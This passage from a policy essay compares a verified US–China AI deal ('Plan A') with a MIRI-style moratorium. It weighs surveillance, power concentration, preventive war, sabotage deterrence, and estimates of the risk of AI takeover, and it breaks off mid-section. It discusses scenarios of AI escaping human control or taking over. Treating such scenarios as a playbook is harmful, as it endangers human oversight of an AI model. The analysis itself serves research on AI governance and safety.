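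Foreign competition might also protect citizens from their own governments. If a government filled its country's AIs with propaganda, people could switch to a foreign one. Alexander is less hopeful about this than the team. He points out that foreign companies comply when the United States tells them to block American users, and only people with some technical skill would get around the block.

The rules would have to bind China as well. Friedman thinks the Chinese system is badly suited to independent auditing and to outside limits on the Communist Party's discretion. This is a serious objection to the parts of Plan A that would let the Chinese public see what regulators were doing and why. It is a weaker objection to limits on chips, because American inspectors could check those themselves. The deal could therefore restrain China abroad without doing much to limit the Party's power at home.

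### A stronger China

In his essay for Forethought, Davidson worries that Plan A would strengthen China too much. China is well behind in compute and algorithms today, but under the plan it would learn the algorithms and nearly catch up in compute. The table gives each country's share of the world's compute in 2040 and its share of the cold storage that would survive if the parties destroyed each other's chips. The cold storage shares match those from before the deal.

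| | United States | China | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compute in 2040 | 35% | 20% | 45% |
| Compute in cold storage | 80% | 8% | 12% |

If the deal failed and nobody destroyed any chips, an intelligence explosion that took the United States a week would take China about ten days, assuming, as Davidson does, that a tenfold difference in compute makes the explosion five times faster. At the stored shares, China would need five times as long as the United States. The United States could therefore lose most of its head start by signing a deal that later collapsed.

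If the parties destroyed the chips, China would return to its old disadvantage in compute, but it would still have the algorithms and probably the latest chip technology. It could also rebuild quickly. 1a3orn notes that China already leads the United States in batteries, power plants, industrial robots and many other manufactured goods. Davidson finds it very plausible that China would become dominant whether or not the chips were destroyed, and he thinks this would probably produce a single global dictator.

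He does not consider the objection decisive, because he thinks Plan A reduces the risk of an AI takeover much more than it raises the risk of Chinese domination. He would like versions of the plan that better preserve the current balance of power.

The present balance looks less attractive to a third country, because one state has four-fifths of the world's compute. At the 2040 shares, no country has a majority, and China would face a four-to-one disadvantage if everyone else joined the United States. Preserving the American lead also does not address Kokotajlo's fear that someone might use superintelligence to end American democracy.

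### What governments could read

Plan A would do the least to limit governments' power over their own citizens. Inspectors would put taps on the data centres' optical cables, and 1a3orn objects that a government could then easily read almost anything people did with AI. The AI Futures Project expects people to use AI for nearly everything by the 2030s, so a government with access to AI traffic could read a company's business plans or an opposition candidate's campaign strategy.

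Some services would offer zero data retention, which means that the company keeps no record of what users ask. But as 1a3orn reports the plan's limits, the whole world could use no more than:

- 100,000 H100-equivalents for consumer services with full zero data retention.
- 100 million for services that provide it only with some probability.
- 100 billion for services that don't provide it at all.

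If companies used all of this, about a millionth of the compute would be fully private, or one H100-equivalent for every 80,000 people. This private compute could run only AIs behind the frontier. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* would let most commercial and corporate use, including chatbots, legal work and medicine, run without records. It would require logs only for riskier work, such as building robots or research relevant to engineered pandemics. Even with that permission, almost nobody could use a private service if the limits left so little compute for it.

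People also couldn't avoid monitoring by running new models on their own computers, because after 2030 companies could no longer release open-weight models, which anyone can download. Few people run their own models now, but 1a3orn compares the option to strong encryption. If enough people use it, a government can't treat its use as suspicious, and everyone else can switch to it if they need to.

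Alexander thinks critics exaggerate the surveillance. He compares the chip rules to American controls on drugs like Xanax. Factories and pharmacies register and submit to inspections, and most other people barely notice. The comparison is fair for chip factories but less convincing for data centres that serve customers, because inspecting them could reveal what customers are thinking, which drug inspections don't do.

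He also points out that people's chats are not private today, because companies can read them. OpenAI banned the account of a person who later killed eight people in Canada, and about a dozen employees had debated whether to tell the police. The company decided not to, but a government with its own access to chats wouldn't have to rely on the company's decision.

Séb Krier, a policy researcher at an AI company, objects more broadly that Plan A would give the state the tools for repression, and that its inspections are designed to catch countries that cheat, not governments that abuse their powers. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* answers that the US government can already see into data centres if it wants to, and can use emergency powers or export controls to take over or ruin an AI company. On this view, the taps spread power by showing foreign governments and the public what American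 officials can already see.

One commenter replied that using those emergency powers today takes a lot of political capital, and that the government might lose in court. Permanent taps would remove some of these obstacles. One of the plan's authors granted that it gives governments a larger role in AI than they have now, and that this is a downside for anyone who expects them to use the power badly.

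Better technology might help keep customers' secrets from a foreign inspector. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes a design in which the inspector would receive only signed hashes, short codes calculated from the data, while the data centre kept the readable data. The inspector could later ask the data centre to put a random sample into a secure system, which would check the sample and report only what the parties had agreed to disclose. However, the data centre would have to store the readable data in the meantime, which rules out zero data retention, and the customers' own government could order it to hand the data over.

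In reply to 1a3orn, a member of the AI Futures Project argued that surveillance would be even worse without a deal, because fewer companies and countries would have frontier AI and the public would know less about it. They said only Plan S, the shutdown, could plausibly be less frightening in this respect. They also said Plan A would still work if it dropped the ban on open-weight models and allowed much more private use.

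Those changes would meet much of 1a3orn's objection, but they carry a risk. Another participant expected open-weight models to help terrorists engineer pandemics. The team member agreed that this would probably happen eventually but thought better defences might prevent the worst outcomes.

### Whether anyone would carry out the whole plan

A government could also accept Plan A and leave out the parts that protect its citizens. A commenter on 1a3orn's essay turned this into a general argument:

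1. Any plan for surviving AI while spreading power needs governments and companies to carry it out.
2. Each such plan has a close variant that is just as safe but leaves the power with those governments and companies.
3. They would rather have the variant, and they are the ones who choose.
4. So they will carry out the variant.

The commenter's example is Plan A without zero data retention. Alexander similarly worries that a government might ban open-weight models but never require companies to publish their algorithms.

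The argument's weak point is its third premise, because the governments and companies don't all want the same variant. Each government wants more power for itself and less for its rival. For example, China would insist on seeing American algorithms, and both governments would insist on inspections. Provisions that protect one government from the other therefore have a powerful defender in the negotiations, but citizens' privacy doesn't. The plan has elaborate measures to keep either country from leaving the deal but, as 1a3orn points out, hardly any to make the two governments respect zero data retention. So the argument is much stronger when applied to governments' power over citizens than to one state's power over others.

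A member of the Plan A team replied that power can be concentrated to different degrees, and that a group of governments, some of them real democracies, would be far better than a single global dictator. That is true, but it doesn't explain why the democracies would keep the parts of the plan that limit their own power. The commenter thinks they might if voters watched closely and chose politicians based on this issue, but is very pessimistic about that.

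The commenter believes that only a shutdown avoids the problem. A moratorium would leave its enforcers with less to seize, because there would be no new frontier AI. But governments could still serve their own interests by exempting a project for national security while everyone else stops. The MIRI treaty allows exceptions to its training limit, and if the two governments with vetoes agreed to exempt a joint military project, nobody else could stop it. Their rivalry makes such an agreement less likely.

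### The same tests for a moratorium

A moratorium would be good at preventing a company from taking over its country, because no company could build a much better AI than its rivals already had. Today's leading companies might keep their customers for years without facing a new competitor, but ordinary competition law can deal with that.

Under the MIRI treaty, countries outside the two-member council would be bound by limits they had no vote on. China would gain no American algorithms, and if chip production stayed low, its share of compute might remain near 8%. This would resolve most of Davidson's worry, but it would also remove much of China's reason to sign.

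The effect on citizens depends on what inspectors need to see. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* suggests that governments could enforce a shutdown with declarations and physical inspections, without digital access to the chips. Officials would then have no new way to read people's conversations. A moratorium that began late would lose this advantage, because inspectors would have to monitor customers' requests.

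A moratorium needs more policing of people. The reader who proposed security clearances for AI researchers, in a comment on the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040 Plan A*, wanted investigators to check that the researchers led stable lives, were not political extremists and couldn't easily be blackmailed. The same reader would also outlaw funding AI research or training anyone to do it, if that were feasible. Officials who decide who counts as an extremist could use the clearances to silence critics, including critics of the moratorium. The MIRI treaty is milder. Its drafters accept that it creates some routes to authoritarian rule, but they think the present course creates more.

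Governments would also keep their existing AIs under a halt on frontier training. Police could still use these models to summarise intercepted messages and pick out the ones that mention a protest.

The greatest danger is a successful covert project, whose AI would be more capable than any declared system. The few officials who controlled the project would have hidden it from foreign inspectors and probably from their own legislature and courts. They could use the AI to take over their own country before trying to dominate any other.

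### Who gets the benefits, and when

A deal would bring economic benefits that a halt would postpone. In the Plan A scenario, the American economy roughly doubles each year, and governments use tradable compute permits to keep it from growing faster. By 2036–37, only 8% of Americans have paid work, according to Rodriguez and Cox. The rest live well because goods are cheap and the government pays everyone a dividend.

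The dividend would make people rich but dependent on the government. Workers can strike, and governments need the taxes they pay. People without jobs have neither kind of leverage, and a government could threaten to stop their payments. 80,000 Hours lists AI replacing human workers as one of the causes of extreme power concentration. Alexander hopes a slow decade would give legislatures time to write rules that preserved their own power at the next stage. According to *Additional research for Plan A*, the team is especially uncertain about how the United States would govern itself during this period, and the subject is further outside its expertise.

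The benefits would also be uneven between countries. At today's populations, the 2040 shares would give the United States about 15 times as much compute per person as the rest of the world excluding China, compared with about 130 times under the pre-deal shares. A deal would narrow the gap, but people outside the United States would depend on their own governments, or on American generosity, for a share of the proceeds.

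Under a moratorium, most people would keep their jobs and the bargaining power that comes with them. They would still get some benefits from AI. Kokotajlo thinks that even if AI stayed at its present level, over the next 20 years it would change the world about as much as the internet did. But people who are seriously ill or very poor might not live long enough to benefit from advances that a moratorium delayed.

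## Which arrangement makes war less likely

A government that expects a rival to overpower it has a reason to attack while it still can. Political scientists call this preventive war. In an AI race, the attacker would probably strike data centres rather than try to conquer the country, but the victim could choose not to limit its response in the same way.

Let *p* be the chance that the rival will overpower the attacker if there is no attack, *s* the chance that an attack would prevent this, and *c* the harm from the war as a share of the harm from being overpowered. Attacking looks worthwhile when *p* × *s* is greater than *c*. A government that puts *p* at 40%, *s* at 50% and *c* at 10% has a reason to attack, because *p* × *s* is 20%, which is more than 10%.

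Leaders may be wrong about how much progress a rival has made. Karl Mueller of RAND, an American research organisation, argues in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, that leaders' beliefs about this progress matter more than the progress itself. He adds that China might not want to attack, since it could let American companies develop the technology first and then follow quickly.

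James Fearon, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks *p* should be low for any country with well-protected nuclear weapons. To disarm such a country, an attacker would have to destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and bombers almost simultaneously. That would take thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. North Korea has a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

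*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which AI speeds up research on undersea sensing tenfold by 2030. By 2040 the technology would have advanced by a century, and submarines might no longer be hard to find. Fearon's chapter mentions that countries could respond by keeping missile submarines in large lakes, out of reach of enemy navies. He argues persuasively that a disarming attack would be a terrible gamble for the attacker, but a frightened government might still act before it knew whether its rival agreed.

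### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose to turn this fear into a source of stability. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. MAIM could begin without a treaty, unlike mutually assured compute destruction, which the parties to Plan A would set up by agreement. Replying to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that states already have the means to do this, because frontier data centres are too large and hot to hide underground easily and most AI companies have poor security. They most want to deter fully autonomous AI research, in which huge numbers of AIs design their own successors.

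The main objections concern whether the threat would work:

- A rival may advance in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, call this a salami-slicing problem.
- The sabotage may fail, or the victim may rebuild elsewhere.
- The saboteur may be afraid to act. Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.
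- A state that gives in loses its AI programme, which is also what it would lose to sabotage. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, conclude that even a credible threat might not deter it.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, in most projections, an intelligence explosion takes months or years, which is long enough to intervene. They also say that MAIM doesn't require retaliation or proof of who carried out an attack, because the aim is to stop a project before it succeeds. This helps explain why a state might fear sabotage, but it doesn't make war less likely, because the victim can still retaliate and may choose the wrong country if it can't tell who attacked.

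They answer some other complaints by saying that the race itself creates the danger, with or without MAIM. They expect that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if they lost hope of sabotaging the leaders or stealing their models. This is a fair argument for preferring MAIM to an unregulated race, and also a reason to look for an arrangement in which fewer governments feel they must choose between sabotage and defeat.

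Other researchers would rather make attacks less useful. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want to deter conflict by making the American AI industry more resilient. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance. If resilience cut *s* from 50% to 20% in the example above, *p* × *s* would fall to 8% and the attack would no longer look worthwhile. But a country with well-defended data centres could also break an agreement more safely. Plan A and the MIRI treaty both depend on being able to disable a cheater's chips, so governments that adopted either would have to accept some vulnerability in their own.

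### How each agreement weakens the motive

A regulated deal reduces *p* by keeping rivals roughly level. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's essay argues that a state's fear depends on its rival's lead, not on the absolute capability of the rival's AI. If both countries raise the same ceiling together and publish their research, neither should expect the other to pull far ahead. If *p* is 10% and the other numbers are unchanged, *p* × *s* is 5%, half the level that would justify an attack.

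The deal does less to reduce the fear that someone will lose control of an AI. A government could be sure that its rival was no further ahead and still believe that the rival's regulators were about to approve a dangerous AI by mistake. Kokotajlo considers this the most likely way for Plan A to fail. If the government couldn't persuade the regulators to withhold approval, it would have a reason to use force.

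A moratorium bans the kind of AI that both countries were racing to build, one that could conquer anyone or escape human control. Both fears therefore recede as long as everyone complies. A moratorium might also reassure Russia more than a deal would, since its two rivals would not acquire top-expert AI. The remaining danger is that someone cheats, and a successful cheater would have a larger lead than under a deal.

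Either agreement would also prolong the period before very advanced AI arrives. In her chapter of the 2025 collection, Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period of uncertainty about what rivals can do, and that a faster, more transparent race might be more stable. Her argument is a good reason not to adopt a slowdown without inspections, but it is weaker against an agreement that lets each country see how the other is using its chips.

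### Chips as hostages

Under Plan A, each country could disable most of the other's AI chips after a disputed breach. If the story's two leaders had not compromised on continual learning, the government that believed the research was dangerous would have had to accept it or attack the chips.

A government could also use the threat in a quarrel that has nothing to do with AI. 1a3orn imagines China concluding that its economy depends less on AI chips than the American economy does, and destroying both countries' chips to come out ahead. 1a3orn also imagines Chinese officials worrying that an unstable American president might do the same on impulse.

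Plan A's figures suggest that the United States would be more tempted to destroy everything outside the protected reserves, because doing so would greatly increase its advantage over China. An American government losing a war over Taiwan might consider it.

China would have leverage of its own in such a war, because it could stop sending the coded messages that keep new American chips working. American officials would know this before the war began, which might make them more cautious but might also persuade them to seize or destroy Chinese chips at the start. Destroying chips is expensive, so governments probably wouldn't threaten it in a tariff dispute, but a war over Taiwan would already do so much damage that the expense might not stop them.

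### Force under the MIRI treaty

The MIRI treaty is unusually explicit about the use of force. Article 12 authorises "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes on AI hardware. A member may take them when it has credible evidence that any state or other actor, inside or outside the treaty, is breaking the treaty's limits to develop superintelligence, or is about to. Scher and colleagues justify this as self-defence under the UN Charter.

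The treaty allows such attacks only as a last resort. Except in emergencies, the attacker must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. It must publicly explain its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It may not annex territory or try to change the regime. In return, members promise not to treat a measured attack as a provocation or retaliate for it.

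Two provisions make force easier to use than this suggests. The treaty presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so a training run a third the size of DeepSeek-V3's could in principle justify an airstrike. Members can also attack without prior approval. The Executive Council reviews an attack only afterwards, and the United States or China could apparently veto a finding against itself.

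Countries outside the treaty have not promised not to retaliate. MIRI cites Iran, whose nuclear programme other countries have repeatedly sabotaged, and North Korea, which built nuclear weapons despite heavy sanctions. The contrast suggests that force would be easiest to use against countries that can't strike back with nuclear weapons. MIRI also warns that if members doubt they can stop an outsider's project, they may abandon the treaty and join the race.

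Both a deal and a moratorium would have to handle determined outsiders. A deal could offer them access to AI that keeps improving, and an outsider that still refused to join would have to overtake members whose own AI was advancing. A moratorium offers less to those who join and a greater advantage to anyone who stays out and succeeds, so its members would probably have to threaten force more often. A moratorium with a few holdouts might therefore lead to several small wars even if it made a large one less likely.

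### A suspicious smelter

A hypothetical case shows how these terms might work in a crisis. In early 2034, American satellites find an industrial site in China that draws 230 megawatts, about what 500,000 H100-equivalents might need. A source says the site contains AI chips, but Chinese officials say it is an aluminium smelter. American analysts put the chance of a covert AI project at 30%.

If the site really is a smelter, Chinese officials may know this but be unable to prove it without letting foreigners in. Under the MIRI treaty, they would have to acknowledge the American complaint within 36 hours and explain the site within five days. The United States could then request a challenge inspection, and if the council agreed, China would have to open the site within 24 hours. Officials could watch the site and search departing vehicles while they waited. With prompt cooperation, the process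 might take about a week. A country has to accept only 20 such inspections a year. Plan A also relies on inspections, but if one government refused an inspection, the two would have to bargain over it.

China could refuse access to the site under either agreement, and it might do so even without a covert project because the site also contained military secrets. If China always refused when it had a covert project and refused 30% of the time when it didn't, a refusal would raise the probability of a covert project from 30% to 59%.

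The American president must then decide whether to strike at once or spend another month investigating. If being overpowered counts as a loss of 100, a mistaken strike counts as a loss of 10 under the deal, because China might disable American chips on which most of the economy depends, and 3 under the moratorium, because there is less AI to lose. Striking looks better only if the expected loss from waiting is greater than the expected loss from a mistaken strike. Under the deal, with a 30% chance that a covert project exists, this requires waiting to carry more than about a 23% risk of disaster if the project is real (0.7 × 10 ÷ (0.3 × 100)). The timing comes from the earlier illustration of a project this size, and the other numbers are assumptions.

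| | Regulated deal | Moratorium |
|---|---|---|
| Time until a real project has top-expert AI | 3 years | 7 years |
| Chance that it gets there in the next month, if any month is equally likely | 2.8% | 1.2% |
| Risk from waiting that would justify a strike | 23% | 7% |
| The same after China refuses an inspection | 7% | 2% |

In all four cases, the president should wait, even though the calculation is biased towards striking because it assumes that a strike would work and leaves out nuclear escalation. A hidden cluster is slow, so there is time to recruit another source or negotiate a visit. A moratorium gives more time but also makes a mistaken strike less harmful, so a president who had reason to think the project had stolen a model might strike sooner.

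If China expects an American strike under the deal, it could use its kill switch to disable American chips first. It would have less to gain by moving first under a moratorium without kill switches. Scher and colleagues mention mutual kill switches as an option to discourage withdrawal from a moratorium, but adding them would create the same danger.

The answer changes if the report concerns declared chips. On Davidson's figures, an intelligence explosion on Plan A's chips might take two weeks in 2033, so a month-long investigation could end too late to stop it. Under a moratorium that kept the stock of chips constant, the explosion would take about a year. Crises would therefore be shorter under the deal, because its stock of compute keeps growing, and a government with only days to decide is more likely to strike by mistake.

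If the smelter were in a country without nuclear weapons, the United States would have less to fear from being wrong. The 2003 invasion of Iraq is a discouraging precedent. United Nations inspectors had been back in the country for almost four months and had found no stockpiles of banned weapons. The United States invaded anyway and never found the stockpiles it had described.

### Recognising a launch and recognising a training run

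Nuclear deterrence works partly because a launch is easy to recognise. 1a3orn notes that the United States and Russia have radar that can detect missiles in flight, and each knows that the other has it. The equivalent for AI would be a panel of experts, known for disagreeing with each other, concluding that missiles might have been launched. Even missile warnings can be wrong. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles that didn't exist, and the officer on duty correctly judged it a false alarm.

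MAIM also differs from nuclear deterrence in when a government has to act. A nuclear power can retaliate after an attack, so it doesn't have to guess its rival's intentions. A government that waits until a rival has superintelligence may be unable to retaliate, so it has to act on a forecast. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. That is a better analogy, but Iran could not strike the United States with nuclear weapons. A closer precedent for two great powers is the late 1940s, when the United States had the only atomic bombs and did not go to war to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. This suggests that governments are more reluctant to start preventive wars against strong rivals than MAIM assumes, although an American government that expected to lose permanently might have chosen differently.

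The analogy fits a moratorium somewhat better than a deal, because inspectors at a declared site can recognise a forbidden training run by its size alone. Under a deal, large runs would be routine. Governments would know far more about each one, but they could still disagree about whether it justified an attack. A moratorium does not have this advantage outside declared sites, where the work behind a forbidden discovery might look like a few people using ordinary computers.

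## How whole plans are compared

A moratorium would leave fewer spare chips behind if it collapsed, while a regulated deal would give alignment researchers better AIs to work with. A government choosing between them has to weigh advantages like these together. It also has to compare each agreement with signing nothing and racing. An agreement that often fails may still be better than the race, but if the race is fairly safe, it may be better than either agreement.

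People have compared plans by ranking them, placing them on a grid, listing what each would need, and writing or acting out detailed scenarios. These methods can give different answers because each leaves something out.

### Ranking plans by political will

Greenblatt (2025) ranked plans by how much political will they need in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*. Plan A needs strong international cooperation and allows about ten years for safety work. Under Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. Under Plan C, the leading company uses its lead of two to nine months, and under Plan D, a small team inside a company does what it can with limited compute. Plan E is the case where hardly anyone tries to reduce misalignment risk. Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E.

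The best plan may not be the one most worth working on. After considering how likely and how risky each plan was, Greenblatt recommended working mainly on Plans C and D. That advice is useful for a researcher at an AI company but less so for a government, which can change the level of political will. Ranking plans on a single scale of political will does not distinguish between different drastic measures. A government willing to take drastic measures might sabotage its rival instead of cooperating with it, or halt development instead of regulating it.

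Kokotajlo's team, which included Greenblatt, later reused the letters for choices that an American president might face in 2029. Plan A became the verified deal with China, and the team added Plan S for a shutdown. The other three, as Hamamoto describes them, are ways of going without an agreement:

- Plan B: The United States sabotages China's AI programme and spends its longer lead on safety. In the scenario, cyberattacks escalate to physical sabotage, and by 2031 the president has to choose between handing power to AIs and moving towards war.
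- Plan C: The leading American company spends part of its lead on safety. A variant called C+ adds domestic regulation that slows development by at least two months.
- Plan D: Companies race at nearly full speed and devote a small share of their resources, at least 1%, to safety.

Eli Lifland, another co-author, estimated how each plan would turn out if the United States attempted it starting in early 2029. The last column gives the range of five authors' views on how likely each plan is to happen.

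| Plan | Years from automated coding to AI that could take over | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance of a great future | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (verified deal) | 6 | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B (sabotage) | 2–3 | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+ (domestic regulation) | 1.5 | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C (leading company slows down) | 1.1 | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D (race) | 1 | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

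Lifland has little confidence in the exact numbers but is confident that Plan A is much better than B, C or D. One reason is that Plan A allows about a million researcher-years of safety work, compared with 200 under Plan D.

Estimates of the chance of avoiding a takeover vary much more for the race (Plan D) than for the deal (Plan A). They range from 70% to 81% under Plan A, but from 10% (Kokotajlo) to 55% (Greenblatt) under Plan D. The estimated benefit of a deal therefore depends heavily on what someone expects without one. It is at least 60 percentage points for Kokotajlo and at most 26 for Greenblatt.

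Lifland's table supports choosing a deal over no agreement, but it has no row for Plan S, so it doesn't help anyone choose between a deal and a moratorium. The authors think Plan S might be better than Plan A, though they fear it would collapse.

### Alignment difficulty and the time left

A ranking does not account for how hard alignment is, but one published grid compares three strategies across different levels of alignment difficulty and different lengths of time until transformative AI. Transformative AI here means AI that could replace a remote worker at any economically or scientifically important task. The first strategy, cooperative development, uses national and international rules to keep trustworthy developers ahead. It resembles a regulated deal but need not include joint verification. In the second, strategic advantage, the United States or a group of allies takes control of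 AI companies and races for dominance. The third is a global moratorium.

| Difficulty of alignment | Under 5 years left | 5–20 years left | Over 20 years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Strategic advantage | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |
| Moderate | Strategic advantage or moratorium | Cooperative development, with more sophisticated rules | Cooperative development |
| Very hard | Moratorium | Moratorium | Cooperative development |

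If alignment is very hard, it doesn't matter who builds the AI first, because nobody could control it. If alignment is easy and time is short, misuse and hostile rivals are the main worries, and a dominant power might be able to suppress both.

A government doesn't know which box of the grid describes its situation. Suppose it expects transformative AI within five years and thinks alignment is equally likely to be easy or very hard. In the grid, a race for dominance is the better plan if alignment is easy, and a halt is better if it is very hard. The government then has to judge which mistake would be worse, and a needless halt would probably do less harm than a race to build AI that nobody could control.

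An agreement would also change which box of the grid applies. If governments began a moratorium three years before transformative AI was due, they might push its arrival more than 20 years into the future. For timelines that long, the favoured plan in the grid is cooperative development, however hard alignment is. The grid is therefore more useful for deciding what to do next than for choosing a permanent strategy.

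### Preconditions and end states

In 2025, researchers at MIRI compared four ways the world might respond to advanced AI: preparing for a halt and then halting, an American national project, light regulation of private companies, and mutual threats of sabotage. They asked what each would need to work and where it might lead. An American project, for example, would have to keep its lead, avoid provoking a war and solve alignment under pressure, and its success would leave one government with overwhelming power. The researchers preferred the halt.

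A regulated deal needs regulators who can recognise a dangerous AI, and if it works, it ends with an aligned superintelligence. A moratorium needs people to obey a research ban for years or decades. If it works, the world still has to solve alignment but has more time to do it.

Listing preconditions makes it hard to overlook a weak point, but it can also make any plan look hopeless. A plan with four independent preconditions, each 80% likely to hold, has a 41% chance of working. A critic who split each precondition into two parts and gave every part 80% would get 17%. Preconditions also tend to hold or fail together, since a government competent enough to find hidden chips will probably run good inspections too.

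### Detailed stories and wargames

Kokotajlo's team wrote Plan A as a story because it thinks most policy proposals stop looking plausible once someone tries to describe in detail how they would succeed. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander adds that the plan should serve as a minimum standard for other proposals. When a politician proposes a data centre ban or a job retraining programme, voters can ask where it is supposed to lead and whether that is as good as Plan A.

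A story follows only one path, and some readers reject the plan because that path is unlikely. According to *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn first felt that too many improbable things had to go right, then decided that this reflected how hard the problem was. Any exact sequence of events is unlikely, including the one that will actually happen. The plan's merit depends on how many other paths also end well, which a single story can't show.

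Krier objects that governments usually draft strategies that keep their options open, not step-by-step plans. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* expresses regret for blurring description and recommendation, but argues that ordinary policy papers are worse because their authors can avoid making any real claims about the future.

Governments can also test one policy against several futures. *The future of AI*, by the European think tank CFG, describes five, ranging from a new AI winter, in which progress stalls, to an intelligence explosion. A register of chips would cost fairly little in an AI winter and be very useful in an explosion. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, similarly supports secure hardware and protection against pandemics because people would want them whether or not superintelligence was near. But a policy that does tolerably well in every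 future may be too weak for the worst one, and Mowshowitz doubts that such defences would be enough against superintelligence.

The team's track record gives some reason to take its technical forecasts seriously. Hamamoto reports that when the team graded the predictions for 2025 in its earlier scenario, AI 2027, it found that AI had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. But Plan A also depends on what presidents would do, and the team's track record isn't much help in predicting that.

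In a wargame, people play the governments and companies and respond to one another, which can reveal reactions that a lone author would miss. But the players don't answer to voters or put their own countries at risk, and a few games reveal little about probabilities. Even if the team's ten or so Plan A games were a random sample of possible futures, two failures in ten would be consistent with a true failure rate between about 3% and 56%.

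### An illustrative sum

To combine the main considerations, suppose an agreement can end in one of three ways: it lasts until its work is complete, a covert project wins, or the agreement collapses into a race. Every number in this table is invented.

| Outcome | Chance under a deal | Risk of catastrophe under a deal | Chance under a moratorium | Risk of catastrophe under a moratorium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
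| Agreement completes | 50% | 15% | 30% | 5% |
| Covert project wins | 5% | 70% | 10% | 70% |
| Agreement collapses | 45% | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| Overall | 100% | 38% | 100% | 38.5% |

A plan's overall risk is the chance of each outcome multiplied by the risk under that outcome, added together. This gives 7.5% + 3.5% + 27% = 38% for the deal and 1.5% + 7% + 30% = 38.5% for the moratorium. The inputs are too uncertain for the half-point difference to be meaningful. For comparison, Kokotajlo's team puts Plan A's chance of collapse at about 50% and the chance of an undetected covert success at about 10%.

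Most of the risk in both columns comes from collapse, and nobody can estimate either plan's collapse risk to within 10 or 15 points, which is enough to decide which plan looks better. If the "dry tinder" that Davidson described for Forethought raised the deal's collapse risk from 60% to 75%, its overall risk would be 44.75% and the moratorium would look better. But researchers under a moratorium might have learned too little to survive the next race, and if that raised the moratorium's collapse risk from 50% to 60%, its overall risk would be 44.5% and the deal would look better.

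We can also use the sum to see when to sign neither agreement. Suppose the original race restarts at its original risk if an agreement collapses, and the other numbers stay the same. A deal then reduces the overall risk only if the race has more than a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe. For the moratorium, the threshold is about 21%.

Three outcomes are too few to describe what might happen. One Plan A co-author thinks an agreement is about as likely to lose much of its effect as to dissolve outright, and under a weakened agreement each side might still learn something about the other's chips. The word "catastrophe" also covers very different futures. Lifland's estimate for Plan A puts the chance of avoiding an AI takeover 30 percentage points above the chance of a great future. The difference presumably includes futures in which a dictator controls obedient AIs, and people may disagree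 about how bad those would be compared with extinction.

### Comparing like with like

Arnold complains that people often compare a naive, badly executed shutdown with a skilful version of Plan A. He accepts that a shutdown's advocates may not be politically skilful, but anyone who assumes that Plan A will have skilful advocates should assume the same of a shutdown. Supporters of a moratorium can make the opposite mistake by comparing a clean halt with a deal whose regulators hand out favours. Plan A concedes that a shutdown is simpler and therefore harder for inexpert officials to botch.

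Estimates of takeover risk from 2025 and 2026 appear to conflict, but differences in how well the plan is executed may explain this. Greenblatt's 2025 estimate of 7% was for a Plan A with strong political will behind it. The 2026 estimates, which imply a risk of 19% to 30%, cover the range of ways an attempt might go.

Political difficulty is also easy to count twice. If governments have a 5% chance of signing a moratorium, and it then has a 30% chance of lasting until its work is complete, the chance of both is 1.5%. That figure already reflects governments' reluctance to sign, so dismissing it because they would never sign counts that reluctance twice. The grid is based on the assumption that all three strategies are feasible in principle, but it excludes cooperative development on very short timelines because the temptation to race would be too strong. A reader who then marked cooperative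 development down as unrealistic would be counting the same difficulty again.

Feasibility matters when people decide what to campaign for, but it doesn't determine which plan would be best. A PauseAI campaigner described meeting a former MIRI researcher who was very worried about human extinction but would not sign a petition for a pause, because a shutdown seemed infeasible. The campaigner was baffled, and signing a petition does take very little effort. A full campaign takes more, so its chance of success matters. By Lifland's estimates, replacing the race with Plan A would raise the chance of a great future by 32 percentage points, and replacing it with C+ would raise it by 15. A campaign for C+ would therefore have to be a little more than twice as likely to succeed as a campaign for Plan A to be equally worthwhile.

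Some comparisons also leave out the possibility that one plan might lead to another. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, doubts that Plan A would work as written, because he expects people and AIs working together on alignment to converge on wrong answers. But he thinks trying it might produce evidence that convinces world leaders to switch to Plan S. In the calculation above, if a third of the deal's collapses led to a moratorium instead, the deal's overall risk would fall from 38% to about 35%. If a third of the moratorium's collapses led to a deal instead, its overall risk would fall from 38.5% to about 36%.

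Governments could switch between some plans more easily than others. They could tighten a deal's limits until it amounted to a halt. They could also replace a moratorium with a deal, although better chips might by then have created an overhang. Returning to cooperation after a race for dominance would be much harder, because each side would have spent years confirming the other's fears.

### Whether a moratorium is a few steps further

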